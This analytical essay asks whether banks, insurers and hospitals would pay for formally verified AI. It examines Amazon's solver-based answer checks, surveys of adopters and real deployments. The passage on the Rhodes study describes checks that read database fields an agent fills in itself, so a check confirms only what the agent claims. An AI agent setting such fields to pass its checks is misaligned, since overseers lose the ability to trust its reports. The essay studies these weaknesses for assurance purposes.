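If these rates held for the bank's reviewers, they would change which product it should choose. With reviewers who catch 39% of errors, the replacement system becomes the better buy once an uncaught error costs about $760, down from $2,500. With reviewers who catch 93%, the break-even point rises to $9,000. Formal methods can therefore also make language models more appealing by improving human review.

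### How a verified check works

Suppose a home-insurance policy pays for damage from a burst pipe if the owner reports it within 30 days. If the home has been empty for more than 60 days, the insurer pays only if the owner shut off the water before leaving.

A language model first turns the policy into variables and rules. The burst-pipe clause might become:

covered = pipeBurst and daysToReport ≤ 30 and (daysEmpty ≤ 60 or waterOff)

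A customer writes that a pipe burst while her house stood empty for ten weeks, and that she reported it the next day. The chatbot replies that the insurer will pay. A language model translates this exchange into the same variables. The premises are pipeBurst = true, daysEmpty = 70 and daysToReport = 1, and the conclusion is covered = true. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes Amazon's version, in which three models translate the exchange separately. By default, the check continues only if all three translations agree in meaning.

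The last step uses a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas. The solver looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false, and it finds one because the customer may have left the water on. It also finds a case in which the conclusion is true. The software reports both cases, and the chatbot can change its answer to "yes, if you shut off the water before leaving". That answer has no counterexample, so the check marks it valid. Amazon's product doesn't block answers itself, so the software of the company running the chatbot has to decide what to do with the result.

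Solvers are most useful when several rules interact. An and colleagues give the example of a park where a pensioner with $35.40 asks about entry in the low season. The ordinary discounted price is too high, but the solver found that buying credits first, which reduces the discount, brings the total down to $35.34. Two Claude models accepted the answer that $35.40 was not enough and gave plausible but faulty reasons.

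### Where the insurance check can fail

The translation can be wrong. Suppose the customer writes that a neighbour shut off the water after the flood, so it was off when she got home. If the description of waterOff is only "whether the water was off", all three models may set it to true, and the solver will then prove that the insurer must pay. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. Using three models protects against random errors, but it doesn't help when all three misinterpret a description in the same way.

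A model translating a policy into rules can overlook an exclusion, for example one for rented homes that appears 20 pages after the rule it limits. The solver will then approve a landlord's claim because none of its rules forbids it. An and colleagues had a related problem with an airline's refund policy, which stated a broad rule and listed exceptions later. Their software missed that the exceptions overrode the rule, and the resulting contradiction exposed the mistake. An overlooked exclusion causes no contradiction, so somebody has to notice that it is missing.

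Some conditions have no exact translation. The policy might require owners to keep their plumbing "in reasonable repair". If the insurer leaves this out of the rules, the check ignores it and can still mark an answer valid. If the insurer adds a variable called reasonableRepair, a language model has to decide whether it is true, and the solver treats that opinion as a fact. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* advises customers to avoid vague language and subjective criteria in the source document, but insurers use words like "reasonable" because they can't list every form of neglect in advance. In *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic*, Byron Cook (2025), the scientist who leads this work at Amazon, recommends the method for tax law or eligibility for family leave, but would distrust a claimed proof that a home furnace will not break.

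Researchers are working on the translation problem. *FOL-Proof* (2026) certifies a translation if it is logically equivalent to at least one acceptable reading of the sentence, and can abstain if the result is inconclusive. This would catch many outright mistakes, but it could still certify an acceptable reading that the insurer didn't mean. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) is more cautious. It first screens medical-device requirements, such as a rule that an alarm must sound above a certain infusion volume, for ambiguity, because a language model may otherwise use one reading without flagging that others exist.

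### What Amazon's 99% measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced automated reasoning checks without describing a test behind the figure in its title. AWS was still using the figure in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits the figure to "unambiguous translations".

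The Amazon team's own paper, by An and colleagues, has the fullest public test. They started with 391 questions and answers about 59 documents. Many of the answers were correct only under stated conditions. They created faulty answers by deleting a condition, reversing a claim or combining contradictory conditions. This gave 377 valid examples and 186 that were not valid. They ran the check three times on each example, for 1,689 decisions in total. Nobody had corrected the automatically translated policies beforehand.

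The check wrongly approved faulty answers 10 times. An and colleagues divide those 10 errors by all 1,689 decisions to get 0.6%, and call the remaining 99.4% the check's "soundness". A check that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, and a check that approved everything would score 99% if the chatbot were wrong once in every 100 answers.

The check's recall, the share of correct answers it approves, was 14.9%. The advertisements omit this figure, but An and colleagues report it and say that soundness is incomplete without it. In 2025, AWS described the product as up to 99% accurate "at detecting correct responses", which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 14.9%.

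Amazon's researchers gave the same examples to other checkers, including language models acting as judges. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and each checker performs as it did in that test:

| Checker | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's verified check | 0.9 | 142 | 0.6% |
| Three language-model judges who must all agree | 2.7 | 307 | 0.9% |
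| One Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge with extended thinking | 4.4 | 522 | 0.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 10.6 | 820 | 1.3% |

The verified check lets the fewest wrong answers through, mainly because it approves so few answers. An answer it approves is only slightly more trustworthy than one that a single Claude judge approves.

In an earlier example, the bank's chatbot saved $10 of staff time per enquiry. If every unapproved answer goes to staff who never make mistakes, the saving falls to about $1.43 per enquiry with the verified check and $5.27 with the Claude judge, before counting errors or the price of either checker. The verified check is the best choice only if an error costs between about $1,100 and $1,600. Below that range the bank should use a cheaper checker, and above it staff should answer every enquiry.

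The range gets wider if people improve the policy. An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the translation of Ryanair's refund policy. Recall rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test had only 62 examples, and the team may have used about two-thirds of them to make the corrections, so the bank shouldn't count on perfect results. Some of the work needed human judgement because the policy was unclear about, for example, whether passengers could claim a refund for a five-hour delay if they had flown anyway.

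When a language model revised its answers using the check's feedback, more of them passed. With human-corrected policies from six businesses, the share that passed rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. With uncorrected policies on the 59 documents, it rose from 10.5% to 23.6% after ten rounds. The check itself decided which revised answers passed, so these figures don't show how many were right. After the revisions, however, it approved answers to only one of 14 questions that had no answer in the documents, while the panel of three judges approved answers to nine.

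The test's main weakness is that the researchers created the errors by altering correct answers, and a chatbot's real errors may look different. The check also adds 5 to 15 seconds to each answer, which could matter in a customer chat.

### Choosing which rules to check

Before a solver can check a rule, someone has to decide whether logic can settle it. A short program can check whether a firm kept its logs for 24 months, but no program can establish whether a disclosure was adequate. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether language models can tell which rules logic can settle.

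Rhodes collected 832 conditions from sources including the EU AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, and the rules of a credit agent already in use. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) labelled each condition as checkable or a matter of judgement, producing about 22,000 labels with repeats and variations. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was at least 0.92 on clear cases but only 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text.

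On the credit agent's rules, the models tended to make the same mistake of calling a rule checkable when it needed judgement. GPT-4o did this for 71% of the rules that needed judgement, though it had almost never done so on regulatory text. The rules looked mechanical because they mentioned database fields such as "customer_consent_logged". A program can easily read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the program would confirm only that the agent claims to have obtained consent.

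Requiring all four models to agree helped on regulatory text, where 97% of the conditions they unanimously called checkable were. But the requirement left them identifying only about a fifth of the checkable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, the unanimous verdicts were right 83% of the time. Rhodes then had a model write each check and tested how it behaved, rejecting any that relied on fields the agent could alter. This raised accuracy slightly, to 85%, but left far fewer rules to automate.

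The exact percentages are uncertain. Only 24 of the credit agent's rules needed judgement, and another language model supplied most of the labels treated as correct for the regulations. When a person sorted 53 FINRA rules instead, the models still disagreed, but they all erred on the side of caution. The four models are also old. Rhodes added a small reasoning model, which made the dangerous mistake on 92% of the agent's judgement rules, but that result is weak evidence about today's strongest models.

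A bank can avoid much of the problem by having its staff sort the rules before launch, and Rhodes likewise concludes that the boundary must be settled in advance. This is manageable for one lending policy but would be far more expensive for an agent that must obey thousands of regulatory rules.

### Checks on medical reports

Many documents contain few statements that logic can prove or disprove. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system the two built for a German expert who assesses damaged medical devices for insurers and courts. Confidentiality rules keep the case files off outside servers, so the system uses a small Llama model that runs on the expert's own computer. Sigloch and Benzmüller trained the model further on 899 past reports.

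HAIMEDA combines three kinds of check. Before the model writes, logical rules confirm that the expert has supplied the required information. Afterwards, pattern matching compares dates, serial numbers and other exact details with the source material. For ordinary sentences, the software estimates how closely their meaning matches something in the source.

The researchers tested each part 100 times, using genuine statements, planted errors and deliberate omissions. The logical rules found every missing input. Pattern matching caught 83% of invented details, and the comparison of meanings caught 72% of invented statements. Only the logical rules come close to a guarantee, and they check the model's inputs rather than its outputs.

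The expert wrote three reports with the system and three without it. With it, writing took half as long and final review took twice as long, and the total time fell by 30%. Six reports by one person are weak evidence that the system saves time in general, but the pattern is plausible for this kind of product because each warning gives the reviewer something to investigate. Sigloch and Benzmüller didn't measure whether the expert trusted the system too much.

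A larger model would probably make fewer errors, but buyers bound by confidentiality rules might then need a more powerful local computer to run it. So better general-purpose models don't necessarily solve the problem for every regulated buyer.

### A certificate based on tests

A buyer could also ask for a certificate before using an agent. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose one that lists what an agent may do, how it performed in simulations and whether it is approved for use. A digital signature ties the certificate to one version of the agent. A computer can verify the signature, but the evidence about the agent's behaviour still comes from tests.

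In their pilot, the researchers examined whether a structured description of an industry's rules helps a language model write better tests. The pilot covered financial technology, banking, insurance and healthcare, using American and Vietnamese rules. The models wrote 1,800 test situations under four sets of instructions, and the researchers compared these situations with 125 legal requirements. They also planted 25 faults in agents to see which ones the tests exposed.

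Tests based on the structured rules covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with about 41% for tests from a plain prompt and 33.1% for tests built around imaginary users. Only the advantage over the tests built around imaginary users was statistically reliable. The structured method was no better at finding faults. When the researchers ran the tests on the faulty agents, the structured method's tests exposed 40% of the faults, compared with 48% for the plain prompt's.

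The tests fell far short of the 95% coverage of requirements that the proposed standard demands, and no agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate needed for approval. Tuan founded the company that develops the system, and designed both the structured rules and the list of legal requirements used to judge them. A language model graded the results. Even so, the results are unfavorable to the product. A certificate like this could help a bank compare vendors, but at present it would leave about half of the law untested.

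### Cheaper proofs, same specifications

With verified output, engineers do not need to translate every answer because they prove the program only once. The main obstacle used to be the labour of writing the proof, and AI is rapidly removing it.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The models and proofs for Amazon's hypervisor component total about 330,000 lines. Length is a crude measure of difficulty, but a shortage of people to write proofs no longer limits projects as it did when researchers verified seL4.

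Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, even though no one has proved it. An and colleagues point out that AI systems for formal mathematics usually start from background theory already written in formal terms. A bank's lending policy and most business software have no such foundation.

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) reports a test of an established verification tool on ordinary Python programs. The tool needs notes in the code that state what each part assumes and guarantees. When an AI agent supplied those notes, the tool could read 98% of the programs but proved only 2% of them correct. The paper's explanation is that the tool lacked formal descriptions of the programs' surroundings and left too much of the proof work to its users. Better AI provers should fix the second problem more easily than the first.

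How much a buyer saves therefore depends on how much of the work is proof. Proving seL4 correct took about nine times as long as writing its code, so a proof that required no human work would have removed most of the combined effort. On New York's Canarsie line, engineers spent 28 person-months writing formal requirements and about nine on the interactive proof, so such a proof would have cut the combined effort by only about a quarter.

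AI can draft specifications too. Amazon's software produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. Customers can also give it test questions and have it work out how to change the rules so that they pass, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). But rules can pass every test and still be wrong about a case nobody thought to include. Neha Rungta of AWS acknowledged this difficulty when the product was first announced, saying, "You don't have the rules of the entire world," according to AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024).

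Someone at the bank must therefore read the rules and decide whether they have the same meaning as the policy. If each rule took five minutes (an invented figure), one person would need about three weeks to read 1,467 rules. A bank could easily afford that for an important policy, and later revisions would need less reading. The bigger concern is how much the reader might miss, since unaided reviewers did poorly on the hardest access-policy changes. Formal summaries like the one Vatsa and colleagues tested could help by showing the reader what a set of rules permits.

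## What buyers say in surveys

Most of the banks and doctors who answer surveys about AI say they worry about its errors, and most of them use it anyway. Respondents can call reliability important without giving anything up, so answers about which tasks firms let AI do and which safeguards they consider less important are more useful.

### What British financial firms let agents do

The most recent evidence from finance is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Firms had until 31 July to respond, according to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), and the regulators published the results on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that took part used AI. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems they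 reported.

Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, four in five said they had deployed AI agents, mostly to help staff make decisions.

| What firms use agents for | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting human decisions | 80% |
| Carrying out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acting alone, except where certain actions need human approval | 22% |
| Starting and completing actions with little human involvement | 2% |

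The last row represents about two firms. Only 16% of firms used agents to send automated messages to customers, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, make payments or approve outcomes for customers. So firms do hold AI back where a mistake would be expensive.

The 46% figure should interest anyone selling verified checks. But "predefined rules" could mean a permission system in ordinary software or just instructions to the language model, and only the permission system resembles a verified check.

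Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report on the *Financial Times*'s coverage of the survey, only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. These answers probably make firms seem better informed than they are, since few would want to look ignorant in front of their regulator.

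These are the conditions for the lemons problem, though some firms seem to want more than a supplier's assurances. DIGIT reports that 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on using outside AI systems, while 40% named information security and resilience. A proof about a chatbot's answers would do little to improve security or resilience.

The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered 118 firms, 75% of which used AI. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs, accounted for 17% of uses. Different firms answered in 2026, and the definitions had changed, but a rise from 17% to 56% is too large for the new definitions alone to explain.

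In 2024, firms rated the safety, security and robustness of AI models as the biggest non-regulatory constraint on using AI, ahead of a shortage of skilled staff. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% reported only a "partial understanding" of the technology, mostly because they had bought it from outside suppliers, and 34% reported a complete one. The sector still moved towards models that are harder to understand over the next two years.

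Firms were using foundation models cautiously. They rated 71% of those uses as low in materiality and only 12% as high. Across all AI uses, they rated 62% as low.

### Financial firms and their supervisors worldwide

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) has a broader sample of 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. The survey ran between October 2025 and January 2026 with support from the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Participation was voluntary, and the sample leans towards small firms and probably towards those interested in AI. Among the financial firms, 71% were at least piloting generative AI and 52% were at least piloting agents.

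Hallucinations and other unreliable outputs worried 70% of the firms and the same share of regulators. In both groups, only data privacy was a more common worry. Yet when firms described what made AI hard to adopt, they most often mentioned a lack of skilled people (41%) and poor data (40%). Unreliable output was not among their top six difficulties. That question was mostly about resources and organisation, so it may have led firms not to mention errors, but their answers are still some evidence against Aguirre's claim that distrust is the primary barrier.

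Regulators care more about explanations than the firms they supervise do. More regulators than firms called opacity a leading risk (56% against 37%). About 79% of regulators called explainability important or critical to their objectives, while half of the firms used a method to explain their models' outputs. Vendors thought about half of their financial clients had little or no expertise in using these methods.

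The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that firms may not insist on tracing a model's reasoning if they are confident that its outputs are accurate, which is close to the sceptics' position. The Centre also describes a "strong preference" for predictable, deterministic models in highly regulated settings, but the adoption figures don't show one. Classical machine learning, at 75%, was only slightly more common than generative AI.

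Caution about high-stakes uses also has more than one cause. The report describes workshops where banks and supervisors discussed a project on explaining AI models. Participants had little appetite for generative AI or agents in high-stakes work, partly because some supervisors had not issued detailed guidance. Clearer guidance was a top priority for 69% of firms in the survey. A bank that is waiting for guidance might start using a language model once the guidance is issued, without asking for a proof.

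Firms and regulators also disagree about who should be responsible for harm. Among regulators, 38% put primary responsibility on the regulated financial firm, compared with 18% of firms. Firms more often wanted to decide case by case. If firms expect to bear less of the harm than their regulators intend, they will spend too little on preventing errors.

Many of these firms could not afford formal verification on their own. Just over half spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, far below the $2.4 million estimated earlier for verifying a second seL4 kernel. They could buy verified software only if a vendor spread the cost over many customers. 55% of firms also found it hard to measure what their AI was worth, which must make it hard to decide how much to pay for a more reliable version.

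### What doctors want before they trust AI

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, questioned 1,692 physicians for its third survey on AI between 15 January and 2 February 2026, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that more than 80% used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. The most common uses were summarising medical research and documenting care.

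The surveyed doctors ranked a clear legal framework for liability highest among the regulatory actions that would build their trust, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* reports that many respondents also stressed data privacy and evidence that the tools are safe and effective.

The previous wave, published by the AMA (2025), lets us compare an explainable model with other things doctors want. In November 2024, 1,183 physicians rated 21 conditions for adopting AI tools, including these:

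| Condition | Physicians who called it important |
|---|---|
| A designated channel for reporting problems | 88% |
| Cover under their standard malpractice insurance | 83% |
| Safety and efficacy validated by a trusted body and monitored | 82% |
| No liability for the AI model's errors | 82% |
| Results at least as good as traditional care | 81% |
| An explainable or "white box" model | 58% |
| Use by other physicians they know | 46% |

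The explainable model ranked 18th out of 21. Its score had fallen from 62% a year earlier, while the share of physicians using AI had risen from 38% to 66%. Many more doctors wanted insurance or freedom from liability than wanted to understand the model. Either protection would compete with assurance, as a developer's indemnity would.

Validation by a trusted body is the answer most favourable to assurance, but a doctor would presumably accept clinical trials or thorough testing as validation, and a language model can go through both. Doctors also preferred explanations to explainable models. When the AMA asked what information would help them understand a tool, 77% valued clear information and references on how it reached its decisions, and a language model can at least supply the references.

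Many of these doctors were not the buyers. In 2024, 36% said their practice considered their opinion on technology but gave them no direct influence over the decision, and another 29% said they had no influence at all. Hospital executives may weigh malpractice claims and software budgets differently than doctors do.

More recently, Doximity, a professional network for doctors that offers its own AI tools, found that more than half of physicians used AI at least daily. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports that they increasingly used it for clinical work such as searching the medical literature, but still worried about its accuracy and its effect on trainees.

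### Why the numbers vary so much

Surveys of British finance disagree even about how many firms use AI. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey that found a far lower rate than the financial regulators did. Finastra, which sells software to banks, found that all but 1% of UK financial firms use AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'*.

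| Who asked | Whom they asked | When | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK technology ministry | UK finance and real-estate firms | Early 2025 | 21% |
| Cambridge researchers | 352 financial firms worldwide | October 2025 to January 2026 | 81% |
| Bank of England and FCA | 196 UK financial firms | July 2026 | 86% |
| Finastra | UK financial firms | 2026 | 99% |

The ministry's and the regulators' figures differ partly because the surveys were done at different times and partly because the ministry's sample includes estate agents. Firm size also matters, since the ministry found that larger firms were more than twice as likely to use AI as smaller ones, and the big banks are well represented in the regulators' surveys. None of these figures measures how much of a firm's work depends on AI, so a bank counts as a user even if just one team summarises meetings with a chatbot.

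Finastra's figure deserves the least weight. A vendor chooses whom to ask and how to word the questions, and it can leave out results that don't help its sales. Finastra wants banks to spend more on technology, so it benefits from the message that everyone is already using AI. A vendor of compliance software has the opposite incentive, because it gains if banks fear what their staff do with AI. Doximity's survey calls for the same caution, and its respondents may also be unusually comfortable with digital tools.

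Wording can distort a survey even when the organisation running it has nothing to sell. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That means 58% of all the firms gave agents autonomy, while 2% of firms in the British survey had broadly autonomous agents. The two results may be compatible if the Alliance's respondents counted agents that act within fixed rules as autonomous, since 46% of the British firms had agents like that.

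### Why buyers worry and adopt anyway

When buyers say accuracy matters and then buy a model that makes things up, their concern may be too weak to change what they buy, or nobody may have offered them a product that addresses it.

The doctors' ratings support the first explanation, at least for explainability. Doctors could rate any number of conditions as important, yet more than 40% didn't choose an explainable model. The survey of financial firms suggests much the same, with 37% seeing opacity as a leading risk. Far more buyers worry about wrong answers, but they can act on that concern by moving to a better language model or having staff review the output.

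For many tasks, though, the second explanation is hard to dismiss. A doctor who wants help with clinical notes can't buy a program that provably summarises a consultation correctly, because nobody knows how to specify a correct summary. The doctor can either use a fallible AI tool or spend the evening typing. If the doctor uses the tool, we can infer little about whether they would pay for a verified one.

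British banks' use of explanation methods suggests that firms take some assurance when it is easy to get. In 2024, 81% of the firms using AI used at least one such method, and more than half used three or more, according to the Bank of England. The most popular methods give the kind of after-the-fact estimate that Rudin distrusts. They worked well with the models banks mostly used then, such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and made up 32% of all uses. The software for these methods is largely free, so their popularity doesn't show that firms would pay much for an explanation.

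Buyers can also act on their concern by keeping AI away from certain tasks, as the British firms did when they used agents for advice but not for payments. Their choice shows that the concern is strong enough to affect decisions when a lot of money is at stake. It doesn't necessarily lead to a sale, because banks already have conventional software that makes payments.

So I expect buyers' concerns to matter little for drafting and searching, where a person can easily correct a mistake, and much more for actions that are hard to reverse. The best opportunity for assurable designs would be irreversible actions that conventional software can't handle, such as settling an unusual insurance claim. The surveys don't measure how many such tasks there are, or how much of the caution about them comes from missing guidance or fear of hackers.

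### Putting a price on reliability

None of these surveys covered what buyers would give up for a more reliable system. The closest is the Geneva Association's survey of corporate insurance buyers, which covered the price of compensation after an error. The price buyers would pay for reliability or proof would be the most direct evidence on whether cautious buyers would reward verifiable AI.

Economists can estimate such a price with a choice experiment. They would show the people who buy software for banks a series of paired products that differ in price, error rate, coverage and whether they come with a proof. Each choice forces the buyer to trade one feature against another. The researchers then fit a score to the choices:

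score = −0.2 × price − 0.5 × errors + 0.04 × coverage + 0.6 × proof

In this invented result, price is measured in tens of thousands of dollars a year, errors and coverage are in percentage points, and proof is 1 if the product has one and 0 if not. Dividing the weight on proof by the weight on price gives 3, so buyers would pay $30,000 a year for a proof. By the same method, they would pay $25,000 a year to cut the error rate by one percentage point and $2,000 a year for each extra point of coverage.

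Suppose a replacement system has a proof and an error rate two percentage points lower than a language model's, but covers 40% of tasks instead of 100%. Buyers would value the proof and lower error rate at $80,000 a year and count the lost coverage as a $120,000 loss, so they would choose the replacement only if it were at least $40,000 a year cheaper.

The weight buyers put on proof, with the error rate held constant, would also help separate the two explanations. If it were close to zero, buyers would care about accuracy but not how a vendor achieved it, so better language models would satisfy them. If it were large, they would value the guarantee itself, perhaps because they could show it to a regulator or a court.

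Even a good experiment would measure hypothetical spending, which people tend to overstate. It would also need to include buyers such as armed forces and grid operators, whose errors can kill people who never chose the product. The surveys above mainly cover financial firms and practising doctors, whose answers are a poor guide to those buyers.

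## What banks, hospitals, armed forces and infrastructure operators have deployed

The optimists and the sceptics could both be partly right if buyers choose software task by task. Buyers would use language models where a person reviews the output and can fix mistakes, and keep conventional or verified software for everything else. Testing this explanation requires knowing, for each deployment, what the model does, who checks it, whether anyone can undo a mistake, and who bears the resulting loss.

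### Banks give language models to their staff

The ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 are all customers of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). This shows that none of these banks has ruled out using Anthropic, but little about how heavily they rely on it.

Anthropic's revenue is more informative, because customers who found Claude's errors intolerable could have used it less. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million in the year to September 2026. Usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of the year, and much of the revenue came without a long-term commitment. However, Franzen doesn't separate regulated industries from the rest.

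Most of the AI uses that banks describe publicly support their own staff. Citigroup's technology chief says in *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* (Kell, 2026) that 87% of employees have adopted Stylus, which summarises, compares and translates documents. Morgan Stanley has had a generative AI tool since 2023.

Bank of America fits the sorting explanation well. Its customers talk to Erica, which has handled more than 3.5 billion interactions. At its launch in 2018, Erica chose among prepared answers rather than writing its own. The bank's newer, generative tool, EricaAssist, advises more than 18,000 customer service representatives during calls and saves nearly a minute per call. A trained employee has a chance to catch a wrong suggestion before the customer hears it. Barclays' US consumer bank similarly uses generative AI to summarise past calls for the employee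 who takes the next one, according to Financial IT's *Barclays Harnesses GenAI to Deliver World-Class Customer Service* (2026).

Other uses leave less room for review. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) reports that Barclays processes about 120,000 client emails a day with Claude. Sorting emails into queues is low-risk, since whoever receives one by mistake can forward it, but a reply can commit the bank to something. In either case, spending one minute reviewing each email would take 250 people eight hours a day. If Claude made a mistake on 0.5% of the emails (an invented rate), there would be 600 mistakes a day to find.

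Citadel, an investment firm, uses Claude for financial modelling. Undetected errors in that work cost the firm or its investors money, so Citadel has a strong reason to check for them.

In other cases, much of the harm from errors falls on outsiders. Indicium AI, a consultancy, describes a system that speeds up changes to World-Check, a database that banks use to screen customers for links to crime. People stay involved, but a wrong entry reaches every bank that subscribes. In 2017, well before language models were used for this work, a London mosque won an apology and £10,000 from World-Check's then owner, which had wrongly linked it to terrorism. A payment of that size gives the owner of such a database little financial reason to pay for proof that its system is reliable.

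### A 98% cut in investigation time

Banks must look for money laundering and report suspicious activity. In May 2026, FIS (2026), which sells software to banks, announced an agent based on Claude that would do much of the groundwork. When a case opens, the agent gathers evidence from the bank's systems, compares it with known laundering patterns and sends the riskiest cases to an investigator. Each conclusion links to its source data, and the investigator makes every decision. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were to be the first users, and FIS planned to make the agent more widely available in the second half of 2026.

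FIS and Amalgamated Bank project that the agent will cut investigation time by about 98%, PYMNTS reports. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, reports that its own agents already halve the time it takes to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*).

A five-hour investigation would take two and a half hours with FNBO's result and six minutes with the projected cut. The two figures may measure different parts of the work. But six minutes is little time for an investigator to read the evidence, follow the links and disagree with the agent. The projection is hard to reconcile with the promise that investigators will stay in control if it includes their time, and if it doesn't, the total time saved will be smaller than projected.

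FIS plans to evaluate the agent on cost per case, the amount of low-value manual work, and review time. It also expects fewer false alarms and better reports, but its list of measures doesn't include the share of laundering the agent misses.

Missing money laundering can be extremely expensive. TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in 2024 over its weak controls. An investigator can reopen a case, but by then the money may be gone. Banks use language models in this work despite the risk of large, irreversible losses. They seem to be relying on the investigator, and on the fact that overworked investigators miss things too.

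### Four firms bar outside agents from moving money

Banks have been much less open to AI agents that their customers choose. In one week of October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab said that outside AI agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Authorised services can still read balances. Schwab was blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, dozens of times a week.

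The banks' stated reasons for restricting AI agents sound like demand for reliability. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that JPMorgan warned of thousands of "rogue agents". Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and will keep its limits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) also describes worries about credentials and permissions. In June, two industry leaders had warned that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't designed for software acting as the customer, according to *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026).

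The banks also have a commercial motive. US checking accounts pay 0.1% interest on average, and an agent could automatically move idle cash to an account that pays 3.3% to 5%. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3% on the $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings.

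An agent with a perfect safety record would threaten those deposits at least as much as an unreliable one, because more customers would trust it. So it is hard to tell how much a proof of good behaviour would reduce the banks' resistance. Bank of America comes closest to inviting such a proof, since it is writing liability rules with agent developers, but a contract can set out who pays without any evidence of how the agent will behave.

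JPMorgan and Schwab are also building their own tools. JPMorgan's is a cash sweep, which moves spare money between accounts. A sweep doesn't need a language model, since a rule such as "move everything above $5,000" would be enough. If JPMorgan builds it that way, it will have chosen a replacement system for a task customers were giving to agents, though mainly because the task is simple.

### Doctors' notes and second opinions

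The most popular language-model products in hospitals may be those that record a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. A randomised trial at UCLA Health, published in 2025, assigned 238 doctors to one of two such products or to neither. Doctors with Nabla's product spent about 10% less time writing notes than those with neither. The saving from Microsoft's product was too small to distinguish from chance. Doctors reported that both products occasionally made errors that mattered clinically.

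Ten per cent is a modest time saving, so hospitals probably have other reasons to buy note-taking products. In a second randomised trial, at the University of Wisconsin, clinicians who used one felt less burned out. A hospital that is struggling to keep its doctors could value the reduction in burnout more than the time saved.

The doctor's signature is the main safeguard, and it keeps responsibility with the doctor. A mistake in a note is easy to correct on the day, but later it can mislead a colleague who wasn't in the room. In 2024, Nabla told the Associated Press that it erased the original recordings to protect patients' data, so a doctor who doubted a sentence had to rely on memory to check it. A hospital that wanted verifiable notes would at least want to keep the recordings, but here that conflicted with privacy, and surveys suggest doctors care more about privacy.

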